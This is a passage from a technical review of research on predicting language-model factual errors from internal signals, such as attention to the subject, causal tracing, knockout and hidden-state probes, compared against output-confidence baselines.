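A weak baseline may explain part of this difference. The Wikidata prompts begin the answer for the model, with words such as "The director is", so the next token almost has to be the answer. A CounterFact prompt such as "Mahmoud Fawzi has a citizenship from" leaves more room for other continuations. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it began with the exact tokens of the reference answer, so they would have marked a true answer with different wording as an error. The model could be confident in such an answer, and its attention might reveal that it was about to use different wording. The researchers chose relations whose answers they expected to vary little in wording,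 which reduces the problem, but they acknowledge that strict grading may add noise.

Mother-tongue questions also have few possible answers. If the model is usually right when it answers "French" and usually wrong when it answers "English", a probe with a thousand attention weights could learn to tell French names from English ones. Adding the model's answer to the baseline would test this.

On the three datasets with two constraints, attention raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, but this gain reflects a flaw in the confidence measure. Many words begin with "u" and end with "d", for example, and a model that can produce several of them will divide its probability among them. A low probability for the word it gives therefore doesn't show that the model is uncertain whether the word is correct. Agreement among samples would have the same problem. A fairer baseline would add up the probabilities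 of all the answers the model treats as valid, which is hard to do in practice.

The combined predictor can be badly fitted too. On the citizenship dataset, its AUROC for the 70B model is 0.70, lower than that of attention alone, although it had the same inputs plus one more. The dataset has only 958 questions, and the 70B model has 5,120 attention weights for each.

Attention also predicted a subject's popularity. The researchers measured popularity by the number of site links on a player's Wikidata page and used a linear regression to estimate it from the attention weights. On players outside the training set, the rank correlation between estimated and actual popularity was at least 0.65 in all three models. We would expect this if familiarity is a common cause of attention, confidence and correctness. Popularity alone predicted errors less well than attention in all 12 combinations where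 the researchers had the figures, but site links are only a rough proxy for how well a model knows a subject.

### Earlier and more specific warnings

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' attention method is useful even if it predicts errors no better than confidence, because it can flag a likely error before the model has finished computing the answer. The predictor can work with only the attention weights from the first half of the layers. For the 7B and 13B models, stopping at that point saved half the running time on failed questions in most datasets, with no loss of average performance. For the 70B model, average performance fell slightly.

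Attention can also indicate which constraint the answer violates. When the 7B model had to find a word with a given first and last letter, it got the first letter right 93% of the time and the last letter right only 23%. The attention probe predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.85 for the first letter and 0.62 for the last. The researchers did not use output confidence as a baseline here because it is a single number for the whole answer. That number may still predict failures of one constraint quite well, so without the comparison it is unclear how much of the probe's success is specific to the constraint.

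They also trained one probe on all the single-constraint datasets together. For the 7B model, this probe did almost as well as separate probes on most of the datasets. For the 70B model, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on songs and from 0.77 to 0.71 on football teams, where popularity alone had 0.76. At that size, the relation between attention and correctness seems to depend more on the type of question.

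### Attention measures from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly measure how concentrated attention is, rather than how much of it goes to the subject. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use the quantity

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the weight that a head gives to token $i$. It is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 0.9 when it spreads evenly over ten. They averaged it over heads and tokens, with no training, and tested five models on five datasets. Its mean AUROC was 0.736, against 0.646 for the entropy of the output tokens.

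The attention score's advantage did not hold on Llama-3.1-8B, where output entropy was the best untrained score. Llama was also the only one of the five models that answered without first writing a reasoning passage. The others averaged about 150 to 520 tokens of reasoning before most answers. Entropy over such a passage may reflect little about the answer, so the attention score may have been compared with a poor measure of confidence. The researchers also evaluated the two scores only separately, so how much attention adds to entropy is unknown.

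In another experiment, they gave the same 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with the correct answers, to five versions of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, from different points in its training. Between one version and the next, attention sharpened more for the 10% of questions where the correct answer had gained the most probability than for the middle 80%. The difference was tiny, at 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it appeared at every step. So as a model learns a fact, its attention sharpens while the answer's probability rises, which is the second premise of the argument that confidence is a confound.

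van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, trains a probe on how far each head's attention departs from an even spread. Its AUROC was about 0.84 on TriviaQA for three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. That is slightly lower than what Cao and colleagues obtained there from perplexity alone, with other models and prompts. On HotpotQA, where a question requires combining several facts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.78 with Mistral-7B, compared with 0.55 for perplexity and 0.62 for maximum entropy. But van Dijk took these baseline figures from another paper, so the answers and grading may differ. He himself interprets concentrated attention as a sign of confidence rather than correctness, and expects some errors to come from sharp attention to misleading tokens.

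Attention to tokens other than the subject can also be useful. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) describes heads that attend more to the immediately preceding tokens in correct answers than in incorrect ones, but almost equally to tokens further back. The comparison covers only the ten best and ten worst answers, so it is at most suggestive. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026), seven models attended more to added instructions on mathematics problems when they failed than when they succeeded. These instructions concerned the response rather than facts to recall, but the result means that strong attention to a constraint is not a general sign of success.

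### Interfering with the subject

An attention weight is only indirect evidence of reliance. A head can attend strongly to a token and copy little from it, and later layers may not use what it copies. Researchers test what the answer depends on by changing the computation and observing the output.

*Causal tracing*, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 and Teplica and colleagues used in their test of shared circuits, compares three runs of the same prompt. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, set out the steps:

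1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher stores every hidden state and notes the probability of the answer, $P_{\text{clean}}$.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens at the input. The probability usually falls, to $P_{\text{corrupted}}$.
3. In the restoration run, the subject is still noisy, but the researcher puts back the clean hidden state at one token and one layer. The probability becomes $P_{\text{restored}}$.

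The *indirect effect* of that location is $P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$. To trace the MLPs or attention separately, Park and Jo restore ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring one layer changes little. When researchers average the effects over many correctly answered prompts, they usually find a peak at the last token of the subject, in the MLPs of the early to middle layers. They interpret this peak as the place where the model recalls the fact.

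The location of the peak effect is less stable for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the answer "Paris" for three prompts about the Eiffel Tower and finds the peak at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording. The peak layer would therefore be a poor signature for individual answers.

*Attention knockout*, the method that Geva and colleagues used to block the subject, cuts a connection inside the model and leaves the input unchanged. The researcher sets the score for the link from the last token to a subject token to $-\infty$ before the softmax that produces a head's attention weights. The weight for that link becomes zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to one. Geva and colleagues did this in all heads of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Knockout tests which connections carry information to the last token, whereas causal tracing tests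 which states are enough to restore an answer. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applies the same idea to Mamba models, which have a different architecture, and also finds that the answer's probability drops when the last token loses access to the subject.

### Why the effects depend on confidence

The raw indirect effect is a difference between two probabilities, so its possible size depends on the answer's clean probability. If that probability is 0.05, corruption can lower it by at most 0.05, and restoration can recover no more than that. Confident answers therefore dominate any average of raw effects.

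Suppose we trace ten facts at one location. Noise lowers the probability of one answer from 0.90 to 0.10, and restoration recovers 80% of the loss. For each of the other nine answers, noise lowers the probability from 0.09 to 0.01, and restoration recovers only 10% of the loss. The average raw effect is 0.071, or 47% of the average loss, because the one confident fact supplies 90% of the total effect.

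Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, therefore use a *normalised indirect effect*:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{\left|P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}\right|}$$

In the example, its average is 17%. When noise barely changes the probability, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can become very large, so they limit it to between −1 and 1. Park and Jo use a similar ratio and leave out answers with a clean probability below 0.1 when they compare models at matched confidence.

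Normalising gives every fact equal weight, but it doesn't make the effect independent of confidence. The softmax is steep in the middle of the probability range and flat at the ends, so the same internal change can produce very different ratios. Suppose that noise always lowers the log-odds of the answer by 6 and that restoring a state always raises them by 3. Suppose also that knocking out attention to the subject always lowers them by 2. The usual measures then come out as follows:

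| Clean probability | Normalised indirect effect | Relative drop under knockout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6% | 84% |
| 0.50 | 9% | 76% |
| 0.95 | 49% | 24% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 6% |

The answers in all four rows rely on the subject equally, but the tracing effect rises steeply with confidence and the knockout effect falls. Comparing changes in log-odds would avoid both distortions in this example. Real models may not behave this regularly, but a difference in either percentage between correct and wrong answers could come from their output probabilities alone.

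Park and Jo provide evidence that normalised effects vary with confidence. They split each model's correct answers into thirds by clean probability. In LLaMA-3-8B, the peak effect at the subject was 73% in the least confident third and 86% in the most confident. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 72% and 77%. In both models the peak was slightly lower in the middle third than in the bottom third, so the increase came in the top third. The table shows a similar pattern, but the measured effects at low confidence were far larger than the table's. The location of the peak did not change.

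They then tested whether diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, depend less on this location than ordinary models do. They sorted the answers into bins of clean probability 0.1 wide and compared the models within each bin. The diffusion models had lower peaks in every bin, so their lower confidence could not explain the difference. A comparison of right and wrong answers would also need this binning, but they traced only correct answers, so the result does not show whether errors have lower peaks at equal confidence.

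### Four ways to reach an answer

Saynova and colleagues are mainly concerned that models can give correct answers without recalling facts. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. For each model, their method, PRISM, builds separate datasets for four scenarios. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and to the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2.

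| Scenario | What qualifies | Example prompt | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | The continuation is not a fact | Nara also enjoyed success in | the |
| Guesswork | A suitable kind of answer about an obscure subject, consistent for only one wording | Sonar Kollektiv originated in | Russia |
| Heuristic recall | A consistent answer about an invented subject, with one detectable shortcut | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of | Ukraine |
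| Exact recall | A consistent, correct answer about a well-known subject, with no detectable shortcut | Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore |

The paper measures confidence by consistency. A prediction counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question, and as guesswork if it appears for only one. To detect shortcuts, the paper checks whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name, whether the name alone suggests the answer, and whether the model gives the same answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject.

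Causal tracing gave different patterns for the four scenarios. Only exact recall had a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. Heuristic recall had no decisive location. But averaging over a mix of 330 exact recall, 340 heuristic recall and 330 guesswork samples again produced a peak at the subject. This matched the usual conclusion, even though 67% of the samples came from scenarios that did not support it when analysed separately. Normalising weakened the peak but did not remove it, so the uneven weighting of confident answers was only part of the problem.

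Earlier studies may have averaged over such a mixture. Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that Geva and colleagues and others had used for GPT-2 XL, all of which the model answered correctly. They found possible shortcuts in 510 of them, and only about 478 looked like exact recall. For example, prompts of the form "[name] is affiliated with the religion of" always had the answer "Islam". Adding noise to the subject tended to have less effect when the prompt itself suggested the answer. A correct answer can thus depend very little on the subject, which limits how well low reliance can warn of error.

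Attention knockout also distinguished the scenarios. The figures are approximate reductions in the probability of GPT-2 XL's prediction at the layers where blocking attention had the most effect.

| Scenario | Blocking the subject | Blocking the other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |
| Heuristic recall | No drop | 20% |

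Exact recall has both the clearest peak under tracing and the largest drop under knockout. Saynova and colleagues suspect that these answers have higher probabilities. If so, the distortions in the log-odds example would exaggerate the tracing effect but understate the drop under knockout. The gap between 80% and 40% is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of scale, and exact recall probably depends more on the subject than guesswork does.

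Comparing exact recall with guesswork doesn't show that reliance carries information beyond confidence. Exact recall had to pass the consistency test and guesswork had to fail it, so the two differ in confidence by design. They also differ in how well known their subjects are.

### The same consistency, different reliance

The contrast between exact and heuristic recall is more informative, because both had to pass the same consistency test. Blocking the subject cuts the probability by 80% in one scenario and not at all in the other, and only one has a clear peak under tracing. The two should give similar results if reliance on the subject merely reflected consistency.

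The contrast also appears in individual samples. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from the tracing effects, and it was right 72% to 78% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. By their counts, when the network assigned an exact or heuristic sample to one of those two scenarios, it chose correctly in 82% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Llama 2 7B. These results are hard to reconcile with a reduction claim that defines confidence as passing this consistency test.

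However, answers that pass the consistency test can have very different probabilities, since a token can rank in the top three with a probability of 0.6 or 0.03. The test is also stricter for some relations than for others. A birthplace has five paraphrases, so the answer must rank in the top three for all of them. A country of origin has 16, so the answer can fail on 11 and still pass. Exact and heuristic samples may therefore differ a good deal in output probability, even though both pass the same test.

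Probability seems to matter within the scenarios. The main tracing results come from the highest-probability predictions in each scenario. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the lowest-probability predictions, the hidden states at the last token had larger effects. They suggest that their consistency test may be too crude, or that models work differently when probabilities are low. The rescaling could also contribute, since normalised effects are least reliable when there is little probability to recover.

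The invented names are a more serious limitation. The model cannot have stored any facts about Serok Nuvrome, so the last token has little to retrieve from the name, and blocking the subject is almost certain to have a weak effect. The contrast with exact recall may therefore reflect how familiar the subject is more than how the model answers. Real people with misleading names would make a better test, because the model might know a good deal about such a person and still rely on the name to guess a nationality.

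The overall result for heuristic recall, which showed no drop, also combines two opposite effects. Blocking the subject made the prediction more probable when the wording of the prompt suggested the answer, and slightly less probable when the name suggested it. The name may still have been important in the second case, because knockout blocks only the direct route to the last token, and only over a few layers. Information about "Serok Nuvrome" could still reach "of" through "citizen", which is consistent with the larger effect of blocking the other tokens.

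Most importantly, PRISM does not compare correct answers with errors, because exact recall contains only correct answers and questions about invented people have no correct answer. Its results support reliance on the subject as a sign of how the model reached its answer, but not of whether the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports that errors based on a real association with the subject can rely on the subject as heavily as correct answers do.

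Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied real questions with both right and wrong answers, using 12 models and four datasets. They trained correctness probes on hidden states at the answer, then blocked attention to the words that name the subject and the property in question. This flipped the probe's prediction in some cases and hardly changed its score in others. They sorted the cases by whether the prediction flipped, so the groups differ partly by definition, but two further tests supported the division. Replacing the subject with one from another question, or removing the question and keeping only the answer, changed the prediction more often in the group where blocking attention had flipped it.

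The models were more accurate in the cases that depended on the question, and these involved more popular subjects. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found the same pattern for attention. Confidence could explain both results, because models are probably also more confident about popular subjects. To separate reliance on the subject from confidence, researchers would need correct and wrong answers about real, equally familiar subjects, matched on answer probability and type of answer. They could then block the subject and compare the change in log-odds. None of these studies made that comparison.

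## Correctness probes compared with the output

A correctness probe can use every dimension of a hidden state, whereas a lens rank or an attention weight is a single number. The probe can therefore detect signals that the other signatures miss, but it is harder to separate from output confidence because the hidden state also contains information about confidence.

### Reading confidence from a hidden state

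The output layer reads only the last hidden state, so a probe there can recover much of the output distribution. Confidence is also readable well before that layer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes probes that use a hidden state to predict semantic entropy, the spread of a model's sampled answers over different meanings. The probes are trained on how uncertain the model was, not on whether it was right. They worked across models and datasets in the middle to late layers, even at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything.

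The researchers also used the uncertainty probes to detect errors and compared them with correctness probes. The correctness probes did better on the kind of task they were trained on, but the uncertainty probes did better on unseen tasks. A general signal of truth should have helped the correctness probes on new tasks too, so it is likely that the part of their signal that carried over was mostly uncertainty and the rest was specific to the training task.

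The topic of a question could provide such a task-specific signal. Suppose a dataset has 500 geography questions, of which the model answers 80% correctly, and 500 sports questions, of which it answers 20% correctly. A probe that detects only the topic has an AUROC of 0.80 on the full dataset, but on geography questions alone its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. Raw token probability, the usual baseline, involves no training, so it cannot exploit such differences between topics. A probe can therefore outperform it just by combining confidence with the topic.

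Conversely, a probe that only equals the baseline may still contain information that the baseline lacks. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares how well a hidden-state probe and the entropy of the first answer token predict whether at least one of a model's six answers to a question is correct. In a Qwen model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.877 and the entropy 0.879. A predictor that used both scored 0.07 higher than the entropy alone, so the two must often have misranked different questions.

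The probe outperformed entropy by 0.15 in a LLaMA model and by 0.11 in a Gemma model, but abstentions may account for part of this. In a comparison that included questions on which the model abstained, entropy performed close to or below chance in both models. A model can begin a refusal with low entropy over the next word whether or not it knows the fact. Recognising refusals is useful, but it is a different task from recognising factual errors.

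### Probing the answer itself

In their influential paper *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) argued that hidden states contain more information about errors than the output does. They tested two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models and two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on ten datasets, and let the models answer freely instead of in a single word. Earlier probes mostly used the hidden states at the last token of the prompt or reply. Orgad and colleagues used those at the *exact answer tokens*, the tokens whose replacement would change whether the reply is correct, such as those of "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They used a language model to locate these tokens.

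The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to. The output baseline shown is the lowest token score in either the whole reply or the answer alone.

| Error detector | Mistral, TriviaQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Llama, Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
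| Lowest score, whole reply | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Lowest score, answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Probe, end of reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Probe, last answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

On TriviaQA, much of the improvement came from measuring at the answer tokens. This raised the Mistral model's output baseline from 0.63 to 0.75, almost as much as it raised the probe's score. With both measured at the answer tokens, the probe led the baseline by 0.10 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama. The same probe would have led the whole-reply baseline by 0.22 and 0.09.

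The probe's lead on Winobias is far larger, but it may have a different source. Models tend to fail on Winobias when a sentence contradicts a stereotype. A probe that detected such sentences would predict errors well without measuring anything about truth, and could do so before the model answered. The AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82 at the end of the question fit that explanation.

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others to see whether it had found a general signal. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but the scoring was generous because it counted a reversed ranking as a success (an AUROC of 0.4 became 0.6). Most of the probes did little better than the lowest answer-token score. The main exceptions were between tasks that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles. The researchers conclude that models have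 several skill-specific signals of truthfulness. The results fit equally well with probes that learn confidence plus cues specific to each dataset, such as the topic in the example above.

Another experiment indicates that much of what probes detect is uncertainty. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise patterns among them from the hidden states of a single reply. The probes easily identified questions that drew more than ten different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models, but sampling would reveal that spread anyway. They were much worse at identifying questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67.

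Using a probe to choose among answers gave better evidence that probes detect more than confidence. The researchers had the probe score all 30 answers to each question and took the one with the highest score, which improved accuracy on all three datasets they tried. In some groups of TriviaQA questions, such as those that the model usually got wrong in the same way but sometimes got right, the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points. But the most frequent answer in that group is wrong by definition, so any method that sometimes picks another answer will look good there. The overall gain is more informative because it also includes questions on which picking a less frequent answer lowers accuracy.

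Orgad and colleagues did not combine the probe with the output baseline, so its added value is unknown.

### Five blocks of output information

In 2026, Li and colleagues measured how much a hidden-state probe added to their stacked baseline of five blocks of output and prompt information. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe used hidden states from a layer about 70% of the way through the model, averaged over the answer's tokens.

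Both tasks came from cybersecurity. In *identifier recall*, the model received a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue number, such as CWE-79. A response counted as an error if it contained an identifier that did not exist. A real identifier for the wrong weakness did not count as an error, so the task tests for fabrication more than for truth. In the multiple-choice task, the model picked one of four options, and any choice but the reference answer was an error. Each model produced more than 8,600 usable responses for recall and about 1,750 for multiple choice.

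The last column of the table gives the gain as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect AUROC of 1.

| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) | 14% |
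| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) | 24% |

All four intervals lie above zero, which counts against the reduction claim. But hidden states added least where they performed best alone. On recall, the Qwen probe alone had an AUROC of 0.94, which would seem strong without an output baseline, but adding the probe to that baseline improved the prediction by less than 0.002.

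A ceiling effect explains much of this, since Qwen's baseline of 0.9889 left almost no room for improvement. As a share of the possible improvement, the gains on recall are close to Qwen's gain on multiple choice. This comparison is rough, because raising a score from 0.98 to 0.99 may not be as hard as raising it from 0.80 to 0.81, but it suggests that the tasks differ less than the raw gains imply.

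The recall baseline came close to the ceiling because of the identifiers in the responses, not because of output confidence. For Qwen, a predictor given only the identifiers in the response had an AUROC of 0.9826, while one given token scores, agreement among samples and stated confidence had 0.8023. The same identifiers could appear in both the training and the test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were fake. The recall result therefore mainly shows that hidden states add little to a memorised list of identifiers.

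Li and colleagues tried to keep the same identifiers from appearing in both training and test data. They could not do this with whole responses, because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of them into a single cluster. In an alternative analysis, they divided the identifiers into five blocks and redefined the labels and hidden states for each block. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.8094 and the gain rose to 0.0285, about the same as on multiple choice. However, they could not rule out that the stacked baseline did noticeably worse here than its own generation signals, which would inflate the gain.

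### What happens when confidence is missing from the baseline

The multiple-choice task tests the reduction claim more directly. One of the baseline's five blocks, which Li and colleagues call generation and sampling signals, consists almost entirely of confidence measures: the log-probability of the answer letter, the margin and entropy over the four letters, the entropy over the whole vocabulary, and agreement among samples. For Qwen, this block alone had an AUROC of 0.8256, while the other four ranged from 0.49 to 0.58. The stacked baseline did slightly worse than this block, probably because the weaker blocks added noise. The full predictor's gain is 0.029 over the stacked baseline and 0.023 over the confidence block alone.

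The researchers then removed the confidence block and repeated the comparison. Together with the main results, this gives four predictors per model.

| Multiple-choice predictor | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Other blocks only | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| Other blocks and confidence | 0.820 | 0.747 |
| Other blocks and hidden states | 0.825 | 0.782 |
| Other blocks, confidence and hidden states | 0.849 | 0.806 |

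Hidden states appear to add 0.257 for Qwen and 0.222 for Llama when the baseline omits confidence, but they add 0.029 and 0.060 when the baseline includes it. The first two figures are larger because they include information about confidence that is also available from the token probabilities.

The overlap can be written as simple bookkeeping. Let $A$ be the AUROC, $R$ the other blocks, $C$ the confidence block and $H$ the hidden states. Then

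$$A(R,H) - A(R) = \big[A(R,C,H) - A(R,C)\big] + \big[A(R,C) - A(R)\big] - \big[A(R,C,H) - A(R,H)\big]$$

For Qwen this is $0.257 = 0.029 + 0.251 - 0.024$. Confidence adds 0.251 to the other blocks, but only 0.024 once the hidden states are present. The difference, 0.228, is the part of the apparent gain that hidden states and confidence share. This shared part makes up 89% of the gain for Qwen and 73% for Llama. So these probes mostly detect confidence, although hidden states and confidence each contain a little information about correctness that the other lacks.

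Llama's gain was larger partly because the main baseline included only the text of the chosen option, while Llama's median reply was 886 characters long. Qwen usually replied with a single letter. Adding the full reply raised Llama's baseline to 0.7689 but barely changed the score of the predictor with hidden states (0.8075). About a third of Llama's original gain had therefore come from information visible in the reply. The remaining gain of 0.0387 (interval 0.0264 to 0.0515) is 17% of the baseline's distance from a perfect score, close to Qwen's share.

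Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network reduced Qwen's gain on multiple choice to 0.0045, with an interval that included zero. The network was also a worse detector by itself, so it had probably learned poorly from so few questions. On recall, the researchers improved the probe by turning each identifier into a short statement that it exists and reading the hidden state of that statement. This raised the probe's own AUROC by 0.034, but its gain over the baseline by less than 0.003.

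Li and colleagues also planned to estimate the gain on recall separately at different confidence levels, but they stopped that analysis because a numerical fault affected the relevant token probabilities in almost every Qwen response. Their averages therefore do not show whether hidden states help mainly with low-confidence answers or with confident errors.

### Code, logic puzzles and arithmetic

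The comparisons also show considerable overlap outside factual recall. *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, from September 2026, examines diffusion models that write computer programs by filling in masked tokens over several steps. A program counts as correct if it passes its tests, and the probe must rank passing attempts above failing ones at the same problem. For DiffuCoder-7B, the AUROC was 0.842 for the probe and 0.838 for token entropy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model included for comparison, it was 0.677 for the probe and 0.703 for log-probability.

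The DiffuCoder figures come from only 95 attempts at 19 problems, too few to establish that the two scores are equal. They also slightly favour the probe, because the researchers reported its best layer without using separate data to choose it. Neither comparison tested the probe and output confidence in combination.

The probe responds to more than programming style. When the researchers made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", it distinguished passing versions from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.670 on 392 examples. But a wrong operator may also be improbable, so the model's token probabilities might have flagged the same changes.

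In logic puzzles, question difficulty was as important a confound as confidence. Kirin probed the looped model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. On answers that had not yet stated a conclusion, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On a new set of harder puzzles, a baseline that included facts about each puzzle did about as well as the hidden states (0.681 against 0.683). The interval for the remaining gain of 0.053 ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain might be zero.

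The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs of answers to the same puzzle, a result that difficulty cannot explain. However, a simple classifier that used the words of the question and the same 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of those pairs, so the information was not confined to the hidden states. The probe's result has also not been reproduced elsewhere. It was right in 53% of pairs on school mathematics, and in 57% of pairs on the same puzzles with a related version of the model, and both intervals included chance. In a separate test of when the model should abstain, the probe did not measurably improve on a baseline that included agreement among several finished answers.

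A study of arithmetic gives a clearer sign that a model's internals carry information about correctness beyond its output confidence. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) noted that models solve "44 + 22" far more reliably than "forty-four plus twenty-two". They identified the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to the model's answers on problems written in digits, then estimated how much those units contributed to the answer on each problem written in words. They call this quantity *loading*.

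In Llama-3.1-8B, loading remained a significant predictor of correctness in all three languages in a regression that also included next-token entropy, the mean log-probability of the answer and two correctness probes trained on problems in digits. The table gives the share of the variance in correctness attributed to loading and to entropy, the strongest of the other predictors.

| Language | Loading | Output entropy |
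|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

These shares average each predictor's contribution over every order in which the predictors could enter the regression, so a predictor can receive a share even if it adds nothing to the others. If entropy explained 20% of the variance and someone added an exact copy of it, each would receive 10%. The significant coefficients for loading are better evidence that it adds something, because they are estimated with the other predictors held fixed. However, they depend on a linear relation between entropy and accuracy. If the relation is curved, the coefficients for loading could reflect some of the effect of confidence.

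The two probes had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.92 on problems written in digits. On problems written in words, neither accounted for more variance than loading, which the researchers calculated without correctness labels. Orgad and colleagues likewise found that a probe's high score on its training task did not guarantee that its signal would carry over to other tasks.

### Named entities in long texts

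The largest gaps between probes and confidence come from long factual texts. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote. For labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity and mark it as supported or not. The table compares a linear probe with two output measures.

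| Model and dataset | Entropy | Perplexity | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, LongFact (long texts) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama 70B, LongFact (long texts) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Llama 8B, TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama 70B, TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

With the 8B model on TriviaQA, entropy beat the linear probe. In long texts, entropy fell well behind the probe for both models. One likely reason is that next-token entropy also rises when several facts could come next. In a text about a scientist, the model may assign similar probabilities to mentioning her birthplace and her university, and entropy will be high even if the model can state both correctly. Semantic entropy, which the researchers adapted to long texts, did no better, with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71. Differences in wording alone are therefore an unlikely explanation,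 but samples that mention different true facts could still raise semantic entropy.

The study therefore cannot separate two possible sources of the gap. Hidden states may contain information about truth that the output lacks, or a cleaner version of the model's confidence in the particular fact. Obeso and colleagues did not combine the probe with the output measures, and they trained only the probe, using labelled entities. The probe's lead of 0.11 on short TriviaQA answers with the 70B model is harder to attribute to a poor measure of confidence, so it is stronger evidence against the reduction claim.

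They also trained stronger probes using LoRA adapters, small add-on matrices that adjust the model's weights. These probes had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.90 on LongFact. Because the adapters change the hidden states, these scores measure what further training can achieve, not what the original model's states contain.

These stronger probes also worked on text that other models had written, typically losing only 0.02 to 0.04. Here the probes cannot be measuring the writing model's confidence, since they have no access to its hidden states. They could still be measuring how improbable the text is under the model whose hidden states they use. To check this, one would have to compare the probes with the token probabilities that this model assigns to the same text.

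Label noise limits all these comparisons. The annotation process caught 81% of the errors researchers planted in Wikipedia passages, and it wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. If the labelling model tends to wrongly flag obscure entities, a probe that detects obscurity would seem better at detecting errors than it is.

### Benchmarks that contain the answer

Some high probe scores reflect the wording of the test answers rather than confidence or truth. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets and up to 12 models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and an invented one. The researchers call this construction *teacher-forced*, although the term normally means running a model over a prewritten answer instead of letting it generate one. On HaluEval, one of the four, comparing the wording of the two answers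 gave an AUROC of 0.98 without using any model internals.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that this construction inflates reported AUROCs by up to 0.43. Their own probe, which reads how hidden states change between upper layers, scored an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval as published. The score fell to 0.62 when the model generated its own answers to the same material.

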